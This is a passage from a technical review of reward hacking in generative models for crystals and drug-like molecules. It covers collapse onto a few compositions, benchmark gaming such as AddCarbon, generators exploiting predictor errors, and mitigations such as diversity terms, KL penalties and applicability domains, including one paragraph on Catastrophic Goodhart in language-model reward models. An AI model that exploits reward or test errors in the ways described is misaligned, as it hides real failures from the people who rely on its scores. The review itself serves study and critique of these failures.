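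The crystals that Prakash and colleagues checked with DFT are consistent with this, although the sample was not designed to be representative. Of the 22 on well-referenced hulls from the final model, 19 contain only metals, and six contain only rare-earth metals, such as Nd₈TmY and HoNdPrTb₅. Another, HgK₁₉, is 95% potassium. Rare-earth metals are so alike that they readily replace each other in a crystal, so many of these proposals may be ordered versions of ordinary random alloys, the problem that MatterGen's developers found in their magnets. Prakash and colleagues list the formation energies in an appendix without discussing them, and they did not test for disorder. They looked for a new exploit only among compounds on sparse hulls, and found none there.

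## Which training methods limit reward hacking, and how well?

A guard blocks only one exploit, and only after someone has noticed it, so researchers have also tried methods that don't require knowing the exploit in advance. Most change the reward to favour variety, while others keep the model close to its pretrained version or limit what training can change. Several clearly reduce collapse onto a few compositions, the failure they were mainly designed to prevent, but there is much less evidence that they stop a model from exploiting errors in the stability score.

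### Rewarding variety in Chemeleon2

Park and Walsh (2025), in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained Chemeleon2, the main comparison in the previous section. One neural network compresses crystals into lists of numbers, a diffusion model generates new lists, and a decoder turns those lists back into crystals. Reinforcement learning changes only the diffusion model. The reward is a sum:

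R = creativity + stability + composition diversity + 0.1 × structure diversity

Creativity covers novelty and uniqueness, and stability is minus the energy above hull. Prakash and colleagues later adapted both terms. The diversity terms compare a batch of generated crystals with known ones. If S is the average similarity between two sets, the batch scores

D = 2 × S(generated, known) − S(generated, generated) − S(known, known),

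and each crystal's credit is D for the whole batch minus D for the batch without it. A repeated crystal gets little credit because it raises the similarity within the batch. So does a crystal unlike anything in the training data, because it adds little to the first term. The reward therefore encourages the model to fill gaps among known materials, and discourages it from going far beyond them.

When Park and Walsh removed the diversity terms, the model converged on nearly identical compositions with small changes to the cell and the atomic positions. The structure matcher still counted these crystals as unique and novel, so the model could score highly on creativity and stability by varying one good composition. Restoring the terms prevented this severe collapse.

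With the full reward, mSUN rose from 7.6% to 26.0% for the version trained on MP-20, and from 15.9% to 61.3% for the version trained on Alex-MP-20, a set of about 600,000 structures. Some collapse remained, since uniqueness in the Alex-MP-20 version fell from 99.4% to 88.7%. Park and Walsh point out that training compares 64 crystals at a time, so it can't prevent repeats among the 10,000 used for evaluation.

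Stability also fell as variety increased. When the weight on structure diversity was raised from 0.1 to 1, a measure of how well the output covers known structures rose from 40.1% to 71.2%, but the metastable share fell from 40.9% to 32.2% and mSUN hardly changed.

The diversity terms also did not stop the mix of elements from shifting. In the larger version, non-metals fell from 27.2% to 16.3% of the elements used, and the densest cluster of output consisted of intermetallics such as Mg₂AgCdPb. Park and Walsh acknowledge that the elements in such compounds could share sites at random, in which case some of the "new" crystals would be ordered versions of disordered alloys.

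### Penalising repeats in MatInvent

Chemeleon2's diversity terms look only at the current batch. A penalty can also count repeats over the whole run, which is the approach of MatInvent, introduced by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*. MatInvent trains MatterGen to produce crystals with a chosen property. In each round it does the following:

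1. Generate a batch of crystals and relax them with a machine-learned potential.
2. Discard any that are not unique, novel and less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull.
3. Calculate the property for a random sample of the rest.
4. Reduce the reward of crystals whose structure or composition has appeared before, in proportion to the number of earlier appearances.
5. Update the model using the crystals with the highest rewards.

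Stability is a pass/fail filter here, so a crystal gets no extra reward for being far below the hull. This removes the incentive that led OMatG to generate the lithium oxides described in the previous section. But a crystal with a false energy can still pass the filter.

Chen and colleagues tested the penalty with a target density of 18.0 grams per cubic centimetre. Only crystals rich in heavy metals such as tungsten, gold or platinum are that dense, so the target pushes the model towards a narrow range of chemistry. The penalty increased the variety of compositions. The filter in step 2, together with relaxation, raised the variety and the SUN share. Across the property targets, most trained models had a SUN share above 45%, compared with 38.7% for the original MatterGen, but the filter had selected crystals by the same three criteria that SUN measures.

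The results on properties are more informative because the values came from DFT. After 250 DFT calculations, the trained model had found 43 SUN crystals with a band gap within 0.1 eV of the target, while MatterGen's own method of steering towards a property had found 11. For magnets the counts were 27 and 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Prakash and colleagues adapted the penalty as a multiplier in their reward, c, that falls to 0 when six crystals in a group share a composition. Multiplying a negative reward by c directly would encourage repetition, since generating a crystal with a reward of −0.5 six times would raise its reward to 0. They therefore use −1 + c × (reward + 1), which lowers that crystal's reward to −1 instead.

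### Using SUN itself as the reward

Negishi and colleagues replaced Chemeleon2's reward with either ordinary SUN or their continuous version, cSUN, and left the rest of the training unchanged. They expected a continuous reward to be easier to learn from, because it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. The table shows results for 10,000 crystals from each model, and every model was trained on MP-20. SUN here counts a crystal as stable if it is no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull.

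| Reward | SUN | cSUN | Distinct compositions | Most common composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemeleon2's own | 26.5% | 0.170 | 6,807 | K (37 crystals) |
| SUN | 42.7% | 0.309 | 4,067 | Gd₅Ir₂ (611) |
| cSUN | 4.8% | 0.540 | 287 | CsHg₅ (900) |
| cSUN with more weight on uniqueness | 39.5% | 0.564 | 1,980 | AcScPd₂ (147) |

Training with the cSUN reward tripled the cSUN score but produced by far the worst SUN, because the model kept generating the same few hundred compositions. CsHg₅ appeared about 14 times in every 160 crystals, the size of a training batch. Copies barely lower continuous uniqueness, a known weakness that the model exploited.

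In the last row, Negishi and colleagues raised the uniqueness exponent from 1 to 10. If two crystals have uniqueness values of 0.85 and 0.80, the second crystal's reward is 6% lower than the first's with an exponent of 1 and 45% lower with an exponent of 10. The change undid much of the damage, bringing SUN to 39.5% even though the model had trained on cSUN. But the three most common compositions in that run all contain actinium, a radioactive metal whose longest-lived isotope has a half-life of about 22 years. These materials may score as stable and novel, but they are impractical for uses such as batteries.

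Ordinary SUN was also vulnerable to reward hacking. Training on it gave the highest SUN score in the table, but Negishi and colleagues consider it unrealistic that one composition could have 611 novel, stable structures. They caution that they tested only one generator, one training algorithm and one dataset.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

Chemeleon2's reward adds its terms, so a high score on one can compensate for a failure on another. If crystal A scores 1 for stability and 0 for novelty, and crystal B scores 0.5 for each, adding the scores gives both 1. Multiplying them gives A 0 and B 0.25.

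According to Prakash and colleagues, *CRYSTAL*, a 2026 workshop paper by Yao and colleagues, multiplies objectives to counter collapse onto a few compositions. The cSUN results suggest that multiplication isn't enough, because cSUN is already a product of stability, uniqueness and novelty, and with its default weights it caused the worst collapse in the table. A product penalises a crystal that fails one test, but it doesn't help when all the tests miss the same fault.

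When a reward multiplies two properties, a model can also raise it by improving only the easier one. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design*, Cao and Wang (2025) trained the generator CrystalFormer to find materials with both a large band gap and a large dielectric constant, which measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field. The reward was the product of the two. Training mainly increased the band gap, and many of the best candidates were fluorides, whose strongly ionic bonds tend to produce large gaps. Cao and Wang suspect that the model predicting dielectric constants had too few high values in its training data.

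When MatInvent searches for magnets made from readily available elements, its reward is the smaller of two scaled scores, one for magnetism and one for element availability. The model therefore can't increase its reward by improving only the higher score. Both averages moved close to their targets.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Cao and Wang also trained CrystalFormer for stability, with minus the energy above hull as the reward r and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to keep the model close to its pretrained version. Their method, CrystalFormer-RL, maximises the average of

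r(x) − τ ln[p(x)/p₀(x)],

where p(x) is the trained model's probability of generating crystal x, p₀(x) is the original model's probability, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective has

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/τ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With Cao and Wang's τ of 0.1, a crystal on the hull becomes e, or 2.7, times more likely relative to one 0.1 eV per atom above it.

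In samples of 1,000 unrelaxed crystals, the share within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull rose from 44.7% to 73.4%. Relaxing the original model's crystals instead raised the share only to 57.8%. SUN rose from 15.3% to 21.6%, although the reward did not include novelty or uniqueness. Training the model further on its own stable crystals raised SUN to 18.3%, about half of that improvement. SUN grew by 41% while the stable share grew by 64%, so a smaller fraction of the stable crystals was new. Cao and Wang also kept the mix of space groups the same as in the training data, so the model could not collapse onto one symmetry.

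The penalty can still fail if the reward has no limit. If the potential wrongly places a crystal 2 eV per atom below the hull, the formula multiplies that crystal's probability relative to one on the hull by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The crystal could then dominate the output even if the original model almost never produced it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this problem for language models. If reward errors are light-tailed, meaning very large errors are extremely rare, loosening the penalty lets the best model become arbitrarily useful. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are less rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original.

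The KL penalty rises only slightly when a model favors outputs that were much rarer in the original model. Suppose a model devotes 1% of its output to something the original produced once in a million times. The KL divergence is about 0.08. If the original produced it once in ten million times, the divergence is about 0.11. If the errors are much larger for the rarer output, the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

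Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the language reward models they measured looked light-tailed. That may not hold for the potentials used to score crystals, since one of them placed OMatG's lithium oxides far below the hull. Chemeleon2 and OMatGRPO cap the reward at the hull, so no error can earn an unlimited reward, whether or not the errors are light-tailed. The cap doesn't help with repacked elements, because their energies were mostly accurate.

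Researchers also disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every output the original model could produce keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that collapse cannot occur. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. A 2025 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues goes further in its title, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*.

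The proof is correct but offers little practical protection, because a nonzero probability can be tiny. If τ were 0.005 instead of 0.1, training would make a crystal 0.05 eV per atom above the hull e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely relative to one on it. A sample of 10,000 might not include it. The variety of the output depends on how large τ is compared with the differences in reward, and a τ large enough to guarantee variety also limits what training can improve.

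The experiments fit this view. A weak KL penalty failed to stop OMatG's drift towards fluorine, and Chemeleon2 lost some uniqueness even with a penalty that Park and Walsh call strong. The published penalty weights can't be compared directly, because the methods scale their rewards and average their penalties differently.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each output's reward by its current probability, which leads the model to produce outputs in proportion to their rewards. Crystal-GFN belongs to a family of models designed for the same goal, but none of its crystals were SUN when compared against LeMat-Bulk. This is because formation energy was the wrong thing to reward, a problem that spreading the output more evenly can't correct.

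### Results from outside the reward

A training method can appear to limit reward hacking because the same software computes both the reward and the final score. The table compares the reward used to train each model with the score later used to evaluate it.

| Result | Energies in the reward | Energies in the test | Novelty in the reward | Novelty in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrystalFormer-RL | Orb | Orb | Not rewarded | Training data |
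| Chemeleon2, by its developers | MACE-MPA-0 | MACE-MPA-0 | Training data | Training data |
| Chemeleon2 with SUN or cSUN | MACE-MPA-0 | MACE-MPA-0 | Training data | Training data |
| Chemeleon2, by Prakash and colleagues | MACE-MPA-0 | Orb, MACE and UMA | Training data | LeMat-Bulk |
| OMatGRPO | UMA | Orb, MACE and UMA, with some DFT | Training data | LeMat-Bulk |

The first three results can't show whether the model learned to exploit errors in its potential, because those errors would raise the test score too. Park and Walsh compared their potential with DFT on 1,000 crystals and found errors below 0.10 eV per atom in the metastable range. That range is itself only 0.10 eV per atom wide, so the check rules out only large errors. CrystalFormer-RL's gain in SUN is somewhat more convincing because its reward did not include novelty.

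Chemeleon2 scored 36.6% mSUN in the independent benchmark, which suggests that its performance is not just an effect of its own scoring. But Prakash and colleagues give no benchmark score for Chemeleon2 before reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much the training improved it.

PLaID++ is a language model that writes crystals as text. Its developers trained it with preference optimisation, which makes the better of two outputs more likely. In the wider benchmark by Betala and colleagues, it had the highest share of stable crystals among the 12 generators (6.4%), but only 24.2% of its crystals were novel and 77.8% unique. About 11% of its crystals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull were both unique and new to LeMat-Bulk, compared with 44% of MatterGen's.

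Training probably caused part of this trade-off, but the benchmark doesn't include a version of PLaID++ without that training for comparison. Stability and novelty also traded off across the 12 generators, most of which weren't trained this way.

### Swapping rewards between two generators

Prakash and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reward from the effect of the generator. They trained OMatG with Chemeleon2's reward and Chemeleon2 with their own reward, then used the benchmark to score 2,500 relaxed crystals from each of the four combinations of generator and reward.

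The last column is calculated as in the previous section. A value near zero means a shallow hull, where metastability is easy to reach.

| Generator | Reward | mSUN | mSUN crystals on well-referenced hulls | Strict SUN crystals | Implied hull energy (eV per atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMatG | Prakash and colleagues' | 45.5% | 871 | 7 | −0.125 |
| Chemeleon2 | Prakash and colleagues' | 43.7% | 1,070 | 52 | −0.907 |
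| OMatG | Chemeleon2's | 18.6% | 362 | 6 | −0.850 |
| Chemeleon2 | Chemeleon2's | 36.6% | 843 | 36 | −0.882 |

Prakash and colleagues' reward gave the higher mSUN in both generators, but only OMatG achieved this by moving to compositions with shallow hulls. Chemeleon2's result with this reward is arguably the best of the four. Its mSUN is slightly lower than OMatG's, but it has about 200 more crystals on well-referenced hulls and seven times as many that pass the strict stability test.

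Prakash and colleagues suggest that Chemeleon2's frozen decoder keeps the geometry reasonable, so the reward steers the composition. The decoder also rarely produces single-element crystals. But Chemeleon2 was also trained with a learning rate ten times lower and much tighter clipping, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the architecture. Höllmer and Martiniani limited training more directly by keeping the elements fixed, as did Su and colleagues in *CrystalGRPO* (2026), according to Prakash and colleagues. This blocks every exploit that works through the choice of elements, but it also prevents training from finding better compositions.

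Chemeleon2's reward did poorly in OMatG partly because each term is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each batch. Raw differences in energy are about 60 times larger than those in composition diversity, but after rescaling, small differences in diversity can count as much as large differences in energy. In a version of the run without relaxation, the total reward rose by 17%, and diversity contributed about twice as much of that increase as energy did. The creativity term was near its maximum from the start, so the model could learn almost nothing from it. Prakash and colleagues found weak optimisation of stability in this run, but no exploit.

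The comparison also depends on whether crystals are relaxed before the reward scores them. Prakash and colleagues followed the usual practice for each generator, relaxing crystals from OMatG but not those from Chemeleon2. When they added relaxation to Chemeleon2 with their own reward, mSUN fell from 43.7% to 23.5%, below the 36.6% from Chemeleon2's original reward. They trained each combination only once, so random variation between runs could account for some of the differences.

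Even the best result may contain an exploit that the benchmark can't detect. When Chemeleon2 was trained on the new reward, 74% of its mSUN crystals had four or more elements, a shift that appeared in no other run. Disorder is most common in compounds with that many elements, and Prakash and colleagues did not test for it.

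## Do molecule generators fail in the same ways?

Molecule generators, which propose small organic molecules, mostly as candidate drugs, fail in largely the same ways. By 2019, researchers had documented both disguised copies of known molecules and molecules that exploited flaws in the predictors used to score them. The main difference is that software can tell exactly whether two molecules are the same, which removes one source of error but does little to stop a trivial change from passing as a discovery.

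### Telling two molecules apart

For most scoring purposes, a molecule's identity depends on which atoms bond to which, and a line of text can record that. The usual notation, SMILES, writes ethanol as CCO, for two carbons and an oxygen in a row, with the hydrogens left out. Starting from the other end gives OCC for the same molecule. Software such as RDKit, an open-source chemistry library, orders the atoms by fixed rules to give each molecule one canonical string.

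Two molecules are the same if their canonical strings are identical. This test has no tolerances, so it avoids the contradictory results that crystal matching can give.

A known molecule can still be counted as new. *Llamol*, which presents a language model for molecules, compares generated strings directly with those in the dataset and notes that this misses alternative spellings of the same molecule. Some molecules also switch between forms when a hydrogen moves or the acidity changes. Polykovskiy, Zhebrak and colleagues (2018), in *Molecular Sets (MOSES)*, removed charged molecules from their dataset to avoid this ambiguity.

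### The two standard benchmarks

MOSES and GuacaMol are the usual benchmarks for molecule generators. *GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) proposed five tests of how well a generator imitates its training data and twenty of how well it maximises a given score. Both benchmarks start with validity, uniqueness and novelty, which work much as they do for crystals. A string is valid if it describes a possible molecule (a carbon with five bonds fails), and a molecule is novel if it is not in the training set.

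There is no counterpart to the convex hull here. The benchmarks instead check whether the generated molecules, as a group, resemble real ones. The main measure is the Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD), which uses a neural network trained to predict biological activity. The network turns each molecule into a list of numbers, and the FCD compares the generated set G with a reference set R:

FCD = |μG − μR|² + Tr(ΣG + ΣR − 2(ΣGΣR)^½)

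μ is the average list, Σ describes how the numbers vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one number per molecule, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the reference set has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a generated set with the same average but a standard deviation of 1 is at distance 1, while a set with the same standard deviation but an average of 5.1 is at distance 0.01.

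GuacaMol also compares the distributions of physical and chemical properties using the KL divergence. It converts both distances to scores where 1 is best.

### One extra carbon

In 2019, Philipp Renz and colleagues built AddCarbon, a generator designed to expose the weakness of these scores, which they described in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*. AddCarbon picks a training molecule, inserts one carbon at a random place in its SMILES string, and keeps the result if it is valid and absent from the training set.

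Aspirin, for example, is written CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. Adding a C at the end turns the acid group into a methyl ester. This changes the canonical string, so the molecule counts as novel if it isn't in the training set.

The table compares AddCarbon with three of GuacaMol's baseline generators. The LSTM is a neural network that writes SMILES one symbol at a time, the VAE compresses molecules into lists of numbers and decodes such lists into new molecules, and Graph MCTS searches by building molecules step by step. The first column is for molecules taken from the dataset.

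| Score (1 is best) | Dataset molecules | LSTM | VAE | Graph MCTS | AddCarbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uniqueness | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Novelty | 0.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| KL score | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.522 | 0.982 |
| FCD score | 0.929 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.015 | 0.871 |

AddCarbon's scores come from *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a web summary of the 2019 paper. The summary's figures for the other models match those Brown and colleagues published.

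AddCarbon gets perfect validity and novelty because it discards any molecule that is invalid or not novel. Its FCD score is higher than every baseline generator's except the LSTM's. The scores clearly show that Graph MCTS is a poor imitator, but they can't distinguish a generator that has learned some chemistry from one that edits its training data.

Some of these copies might be useful, since a small change can greatly alter a molecule's activity. But as with element swaps in crystals, proposing them doesn't require a sophisticated model.

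MOSES has more measures, but most of them would also miss this trick. Several use Tanimoto similarity, which divides the number of structural features two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 36, the similarity is 36/(40 + 50 − 36), or 0.67. The last column below follows from the definitions and is not a measured result.

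| MOSES measure | What counts as good | Effect of copying with one added carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest reference molecule | High similarity | Little, because near-copies of real molecules look realistic |
| Internal diversity | Low average similarity within the generated set | Little, because the originals are diverse |
| Scaffold similarity, ordinary test set | The same mix of ring systems and linking chains | Little if the carbon lands on a side chain |
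| Scaffold similarity, separate scaffold test set | Ring systems missing from the training set | Large, because most copies keep a training scaffold |

The last measure is the most useful here. Polykovskiy and colleagues set aside 176,226 molecules whose scaffolds appear nowhere in the training set. A model that copies training molecules and adds a carbon to each could match one of these scaffolds only if the extra carbon happened to change a ring or a linking chain in the right way.

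### What has changed since 2019

Renz and colleagues recommended measuring the probability a model assigns to real molecules it wasn't trained on. AddCarbon would do very badly on this test, because it gives zero probability to any molecule that isn't one carbon away from a training molecule. But some generators can't calculate the probabilities of the samples they produce. Polykovskiy and colleagues had limited MOSES to measures based on samples so that it could cover both kinds of generator.

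Basic novelty is still in use, although it barely separates current models. *Beyond Flat Walks (2026)* reports GuacaMol results for five versions of a generator. All have a uniqueness of 1.000, and their novelty ranges from 0.987 to 0.998. The version with the highest novelty also has the worst FCD, at 1.799, while the one with the lowest novelty has the best, at 0.871. (These are raw distances, so lower is better.)

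For comparison, the paper also scores a sample of training molecules, which has an FCD of 0.527 and zero novelty, and reports separate results for novel molecules only. Scoring only novel molecules stops exact copies from improving the FCD, but it would not change AddCarbon's score because all its output counts as novel.

*MAGNet (2023)* reports that the FCD, one of the older measures, is a weak indicator of structural diversity, and that a model can achieve an excellent FCD while misrepresenting the less common molecular shapes.

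Özcelik and Grisoni (2025) generated about a billion designs for *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery* and found that the number of molecules generated also affects the scores. They trained three kinds of language model on 1.5 million molecules, then fine-tuned them on small sets of molecules active against three proteins. The FCD fell as they generated more designs and levelled off only beyond 10,000, which is more than most studies use. For the models before fine-tuning, it levelled off only beyond a million. Uniqueness also fell, and the ranking of the models could change with the number of designs.

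In a comparison of real molecules, FCD was misleading for two of the three proteins, with inactive molecules getting a lower (better) FCD to the fine-tuning set than active ones. Özcelik and Grisoni attribute this to the number of inactive molecules, which was about nine times the number of active ones. A developer could therefore improve a model's FCD just by generating more molecules.

They suggest comparing sets of equal size, treating uniqueness only as a basic check for collapse, and counting the distinct substructures in the output. These changes make comparisons fairer but don't solve the copying problem, because AddCarbon would produce about as many distinct substructures as its varied training set contains.

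### Maximising the wrong number

Many drug researchers use generators to search for molecules that score highly on particular properties. One popular target is penalised logP. A molecule's logP measures how much more readily it dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water. The penalised version subtracts a score for how hard the molecule is to synthesise and a penalty for large rings.

The usual software estimate of logP adds up contributions from individual atoms. Each extra CH₂ group in a plain carbon chain adds about 0.39, so a chain of 50 carbons has an estimated logP of about 20, and a chain of 100 has about 39. A common rule of thumb for oral drugs sets the limit at 5. The chain has no rings to penalize, and the synthesis score subtracts at most 10, so a generator can raise the total without limit by making the chain longer.

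*Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold (2021)* found that maximising a version of penalised logP could produce unrealistic molecules, and described those from models that ignored their training data as particularly odd. Penalised logP is still used as a target, including in *HALO (2026)*, which used it alongside other properties to test a fine-tuned language model.

The HALO results also show why invalid molecules belong in the denominator. In the test that required the model to keep a given molecule's exact structure, one set of targets had a 100% success rate on at least one property, but software couldn't read 39.8% of the outputs. Unreadable outputs can't count as successes, so the success rate over all outputs was at most 60.2%. The other set of targets had a better result, with a 73.8% success rate and no unreadable outputs.

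Docking scores have a different weakness. A docking program estimates how well a molecule fits into a pocket on a protein, and more contact between the two usually improves the score. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a perspective article on drug design, gives the example of a generator that adds long, flexible carbon chains to increase contact. This improves the score but makes the molecule harder to make and less able to cross membranes. The article does not measure how often this happens.

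Some generators also place the molecule in the protein's pocket. *MolCRAFT (2024)* reports that many of these placements changed drastically when a docking program recalculated them, and that some had atoms clashing with the protein. A score taken after redocking therefore depends partly on the docking program, just as a crystal's score after relaxation depends partly on the potential.

Molecules can also have large energy errors even when their atoms move little during relaxation. *Atomic Design Transformer (2026)* relaxed its molecules with xTB, a fast approximate quantum method. In one molecule, the non-hydrogen atoms moved by only 0.47 Å, within the paper's 0.5 Å limit for a clean geometry. But its energy fell by 10.14 eV, more than enough to break two ordinary carbon–carbon bonds. Some of that drop may have come from the hydrogens, which the distance leaves out.

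### Testing a predictor against its twins

Most drug properties are too expensive to measure for every proposed molecule, so researchers train a predictor on past measurements and use its output as the generator's reward. Renz and colleagues devised a test for whether a generator exploits the predictor's quirks.

They took measurements for three proteins (EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2) and split each dataset into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules. They then trained three predictors:

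1. The optimisation predictor learns from the first half and supplies the reward.
2. The model control learns from the same half, but with a different random seed.
3. The data control learns from the second half.

Each predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether a molecule is active. If 80 of 100 trees vote yes, the score is 0.8. Only the first predictor influences the generator. If the generated molecules are really active, the other two should also give them high scores.

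Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times each per protein. The optimisation score rose, but both control scores lagged behind, and the data control score sometimes fell. The researchers concluded that the generators were exploiting features specific to one predictor or one half of the data, and recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

That remedy sets aside data that could have improved the reward. The EGFR dataset had only 40 active molecules among 842, which leaves 20 for each half.

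### Did the predictors already disagree?

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, argued that the generators might not be the cause of the failures. Two predictors can be equally accurate overall and still give their highest scores to different molecules. Choosing molecules that score highly on one will then produce a gap between the two predictors' scores, even without a generator.

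The researchers held back a tenth of each dataset, added close relatives of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and scored all of these molecules with all three predictors. Among the top-scoring molecules, the optimisation and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2.

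Langevin and colleagues then calculated the range of control scores to expect at each stage of the search, given the optimisation scores reached. The control scores never fell below this range.

Next they built two cases in which the predictors agreed from the start. For JAK2, they used more trees and made each tree less sensitive to individual molecules. For another protein, ALDH1, they put similar molecules in opposite halves of the data. The large gap disappeared in both cases.

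This is good evidence that disagreement between predictors can produce much of the gap, but it doesn't rule out exploitation by the generators. The expected range was meant to contain 95% of individual molecules, but the plotted control scores were averages over many molecules. Averages vary much less than individual scores, so an average control score could be well below its expected value and still fall within the range. Initial disagreement also can't easily explain a control score that falls while the optimisation score rises, unless the held-out molecules show the same pattern.

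In the second experiment, Langevin and colleagues used predictors that agreed, but they also started each search from the held-out molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a general database. Starting closer to the predictors' training data could have narrowed the gap by itself.

Langevin and colleagues conclude more firmly than their test allows that disagreement between predictors explains the original results, though they acknowledge that generators may still exploit biases. They also found that agreement between predictors doesn't guarantee sensible chemistry. In both new cases, the LSTM proposed molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three predictors use the same kind of structural features and learn from similar data, so they can miss the same problems.

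The size of the gap between two predictors' scores matters more than its cause to someone choosing which molecules to make. A high score from one predictor is weak evidence if an equally good predictor gives a much lower one, whether the generator exploited an error in the first predictor or the dataset was too small.

### Staying where the predictors are reliable

Another approach is to give no reward to molecules that are too unlike the predictor's training data. The region where a predictor is reasonably reliable is called its applicability domain. If a generator optimises several properties, the predictor for each property has its own training data and therefore its own domain, and these domains may barely overlap.

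Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, introduced DyRAMO to find a workable compromise. It sets a minimum similarity ρᵢ for each property i. A molecule is inside that property's domain if its Tanimoto similarity to at least one molecule in the predictor's training data reaches ρᵢ. The reward is

(v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × … × vₙ^wₙ)^(1/(w₁ + … + wₙ)) inside every domain, and 0 otherwise,

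where vᵢ measures how desirable the predicted property is, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. With equal weights and values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the reward is 0.80. If the molecule falls just outside one domain, the reward is 0.

High similarity limits make the predictions more reliable but can leave no region where all the domains overlap. DyRAMO therefore repeats three steps:

1. Choose a similarity limit for each property.
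2. Run the generator with the reward above.
3. Score the run by multiplying the average reward of its top 10% of molecules by the geometric mean of the similarity limits, after rescaling each limit to between 0 and 1.

Three properties with 80 possible limits each give 512,000 combinations. DyRAMO tries 40 of them. It picks the first ten at random and the rest by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next limits.

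Yoshizawa and colleagues tested DyRAMO by searching for molecules that would block EGFR, a target in cancer treatment, resist breakdown in the body and cross membranes. The search produced limits of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane crossing. The run score reached about 0.38, while scores with randomly chosen limits stayed between 0 and 0.2. Many of the proposed molecules contained quinazoline, a ring system typical of known EGFR drugs. Without the limits, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs.

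Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and DyRAMO still proposed one of them, gefitinib. This is less impressive if the generator had already learned the drug. The generator was trained on 224,153 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of bioactive molecules, and the researchers describe removing the drugs only from the predictors' data.

A harder test removed 777 molecules that linked the three datasets. Among them, DyRAMO rediscovered several known inhibitors that laboratory measurements had already shown to be potent. The evidence for the new molecules still consists only of predictions.

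DyRAMO limits how far molecules can be from the predictors' training data, whereas the KL penalty used for crystal generators limits the distance from the original generator. Molecules outside these limits get no reward, however large the prediction error, but errors inside them are still rewarded. Yoshizawa and colleagues warn that even similar molecules can have very different activities. The limits also became much looser when they increased the number of properties from three to 13, so the method protects less well in projects with many requirements.

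DyRAMO is also designed to favour familiar chemistry. A training molecule altered by AddCarbon would usually be well inside the domain, so the method addresses unreliable predictions but not trivial novelty.

### Can anyone make the molecule?

A molecule can pass all these tests and still be impractical to make. The synthetic accessibility (SA) score quickly estimates how hard a molecule is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10 (hard), mostly by adding up contributions from the molecule's fragments. Polykovskiy and colleagues caution that it does not adequately assess up-to-date chemical structures, though they consider it useful for comparing sets of molecules.

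The score depends heavily on fragments, so a generator could in principle lower it by joining common fragments in a way that no practical reaction can achieve. The long carbon chains that exploit penalised logP also consist entirely of common fragments.

Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, used a stricter test, a program that searches for a sequence of reactions leading to each molecule. With it, they measured how often leading generators proposed molecules that chemists could not readily make. They found that simple synthesis scores can steer a generator towards more practical molecules, so the scores have some value despite their flaws.

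The review *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* says that molecules from generators that optimize for a score may be harder to make than those from generators that only imitate known molecules. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, published in May 2026, still lists poor synthesizability among the persistent failures of molecule generators, along with collapse onto a narrow range of outputs and rewards that don't match the real goal.

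A generator can avoid relying on a synthesis score by building molecules only from available ingredients, using reliable reactions. Each proposal then comes with a plausible recipe. But Brown and colleagues note that this may drastically reduce the range of molecules the generator can explore.

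## Which checks separate a real discovery from a high score?

Real discoveries are rare among generated crystals, so even an accurate filter can let through mostly failures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are real discoveries, meaning they are new and a laboratory could make them. A filter that keeps 90% of the real discoveries and 5% of the rest would let through 90 real discoveries and 495 failures.

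| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| After the filter | 90 | 495 | 585 |

The filter gets only 5% of the candidates wrong, yet just 90 of the 585 that pass, about 15%, are real.

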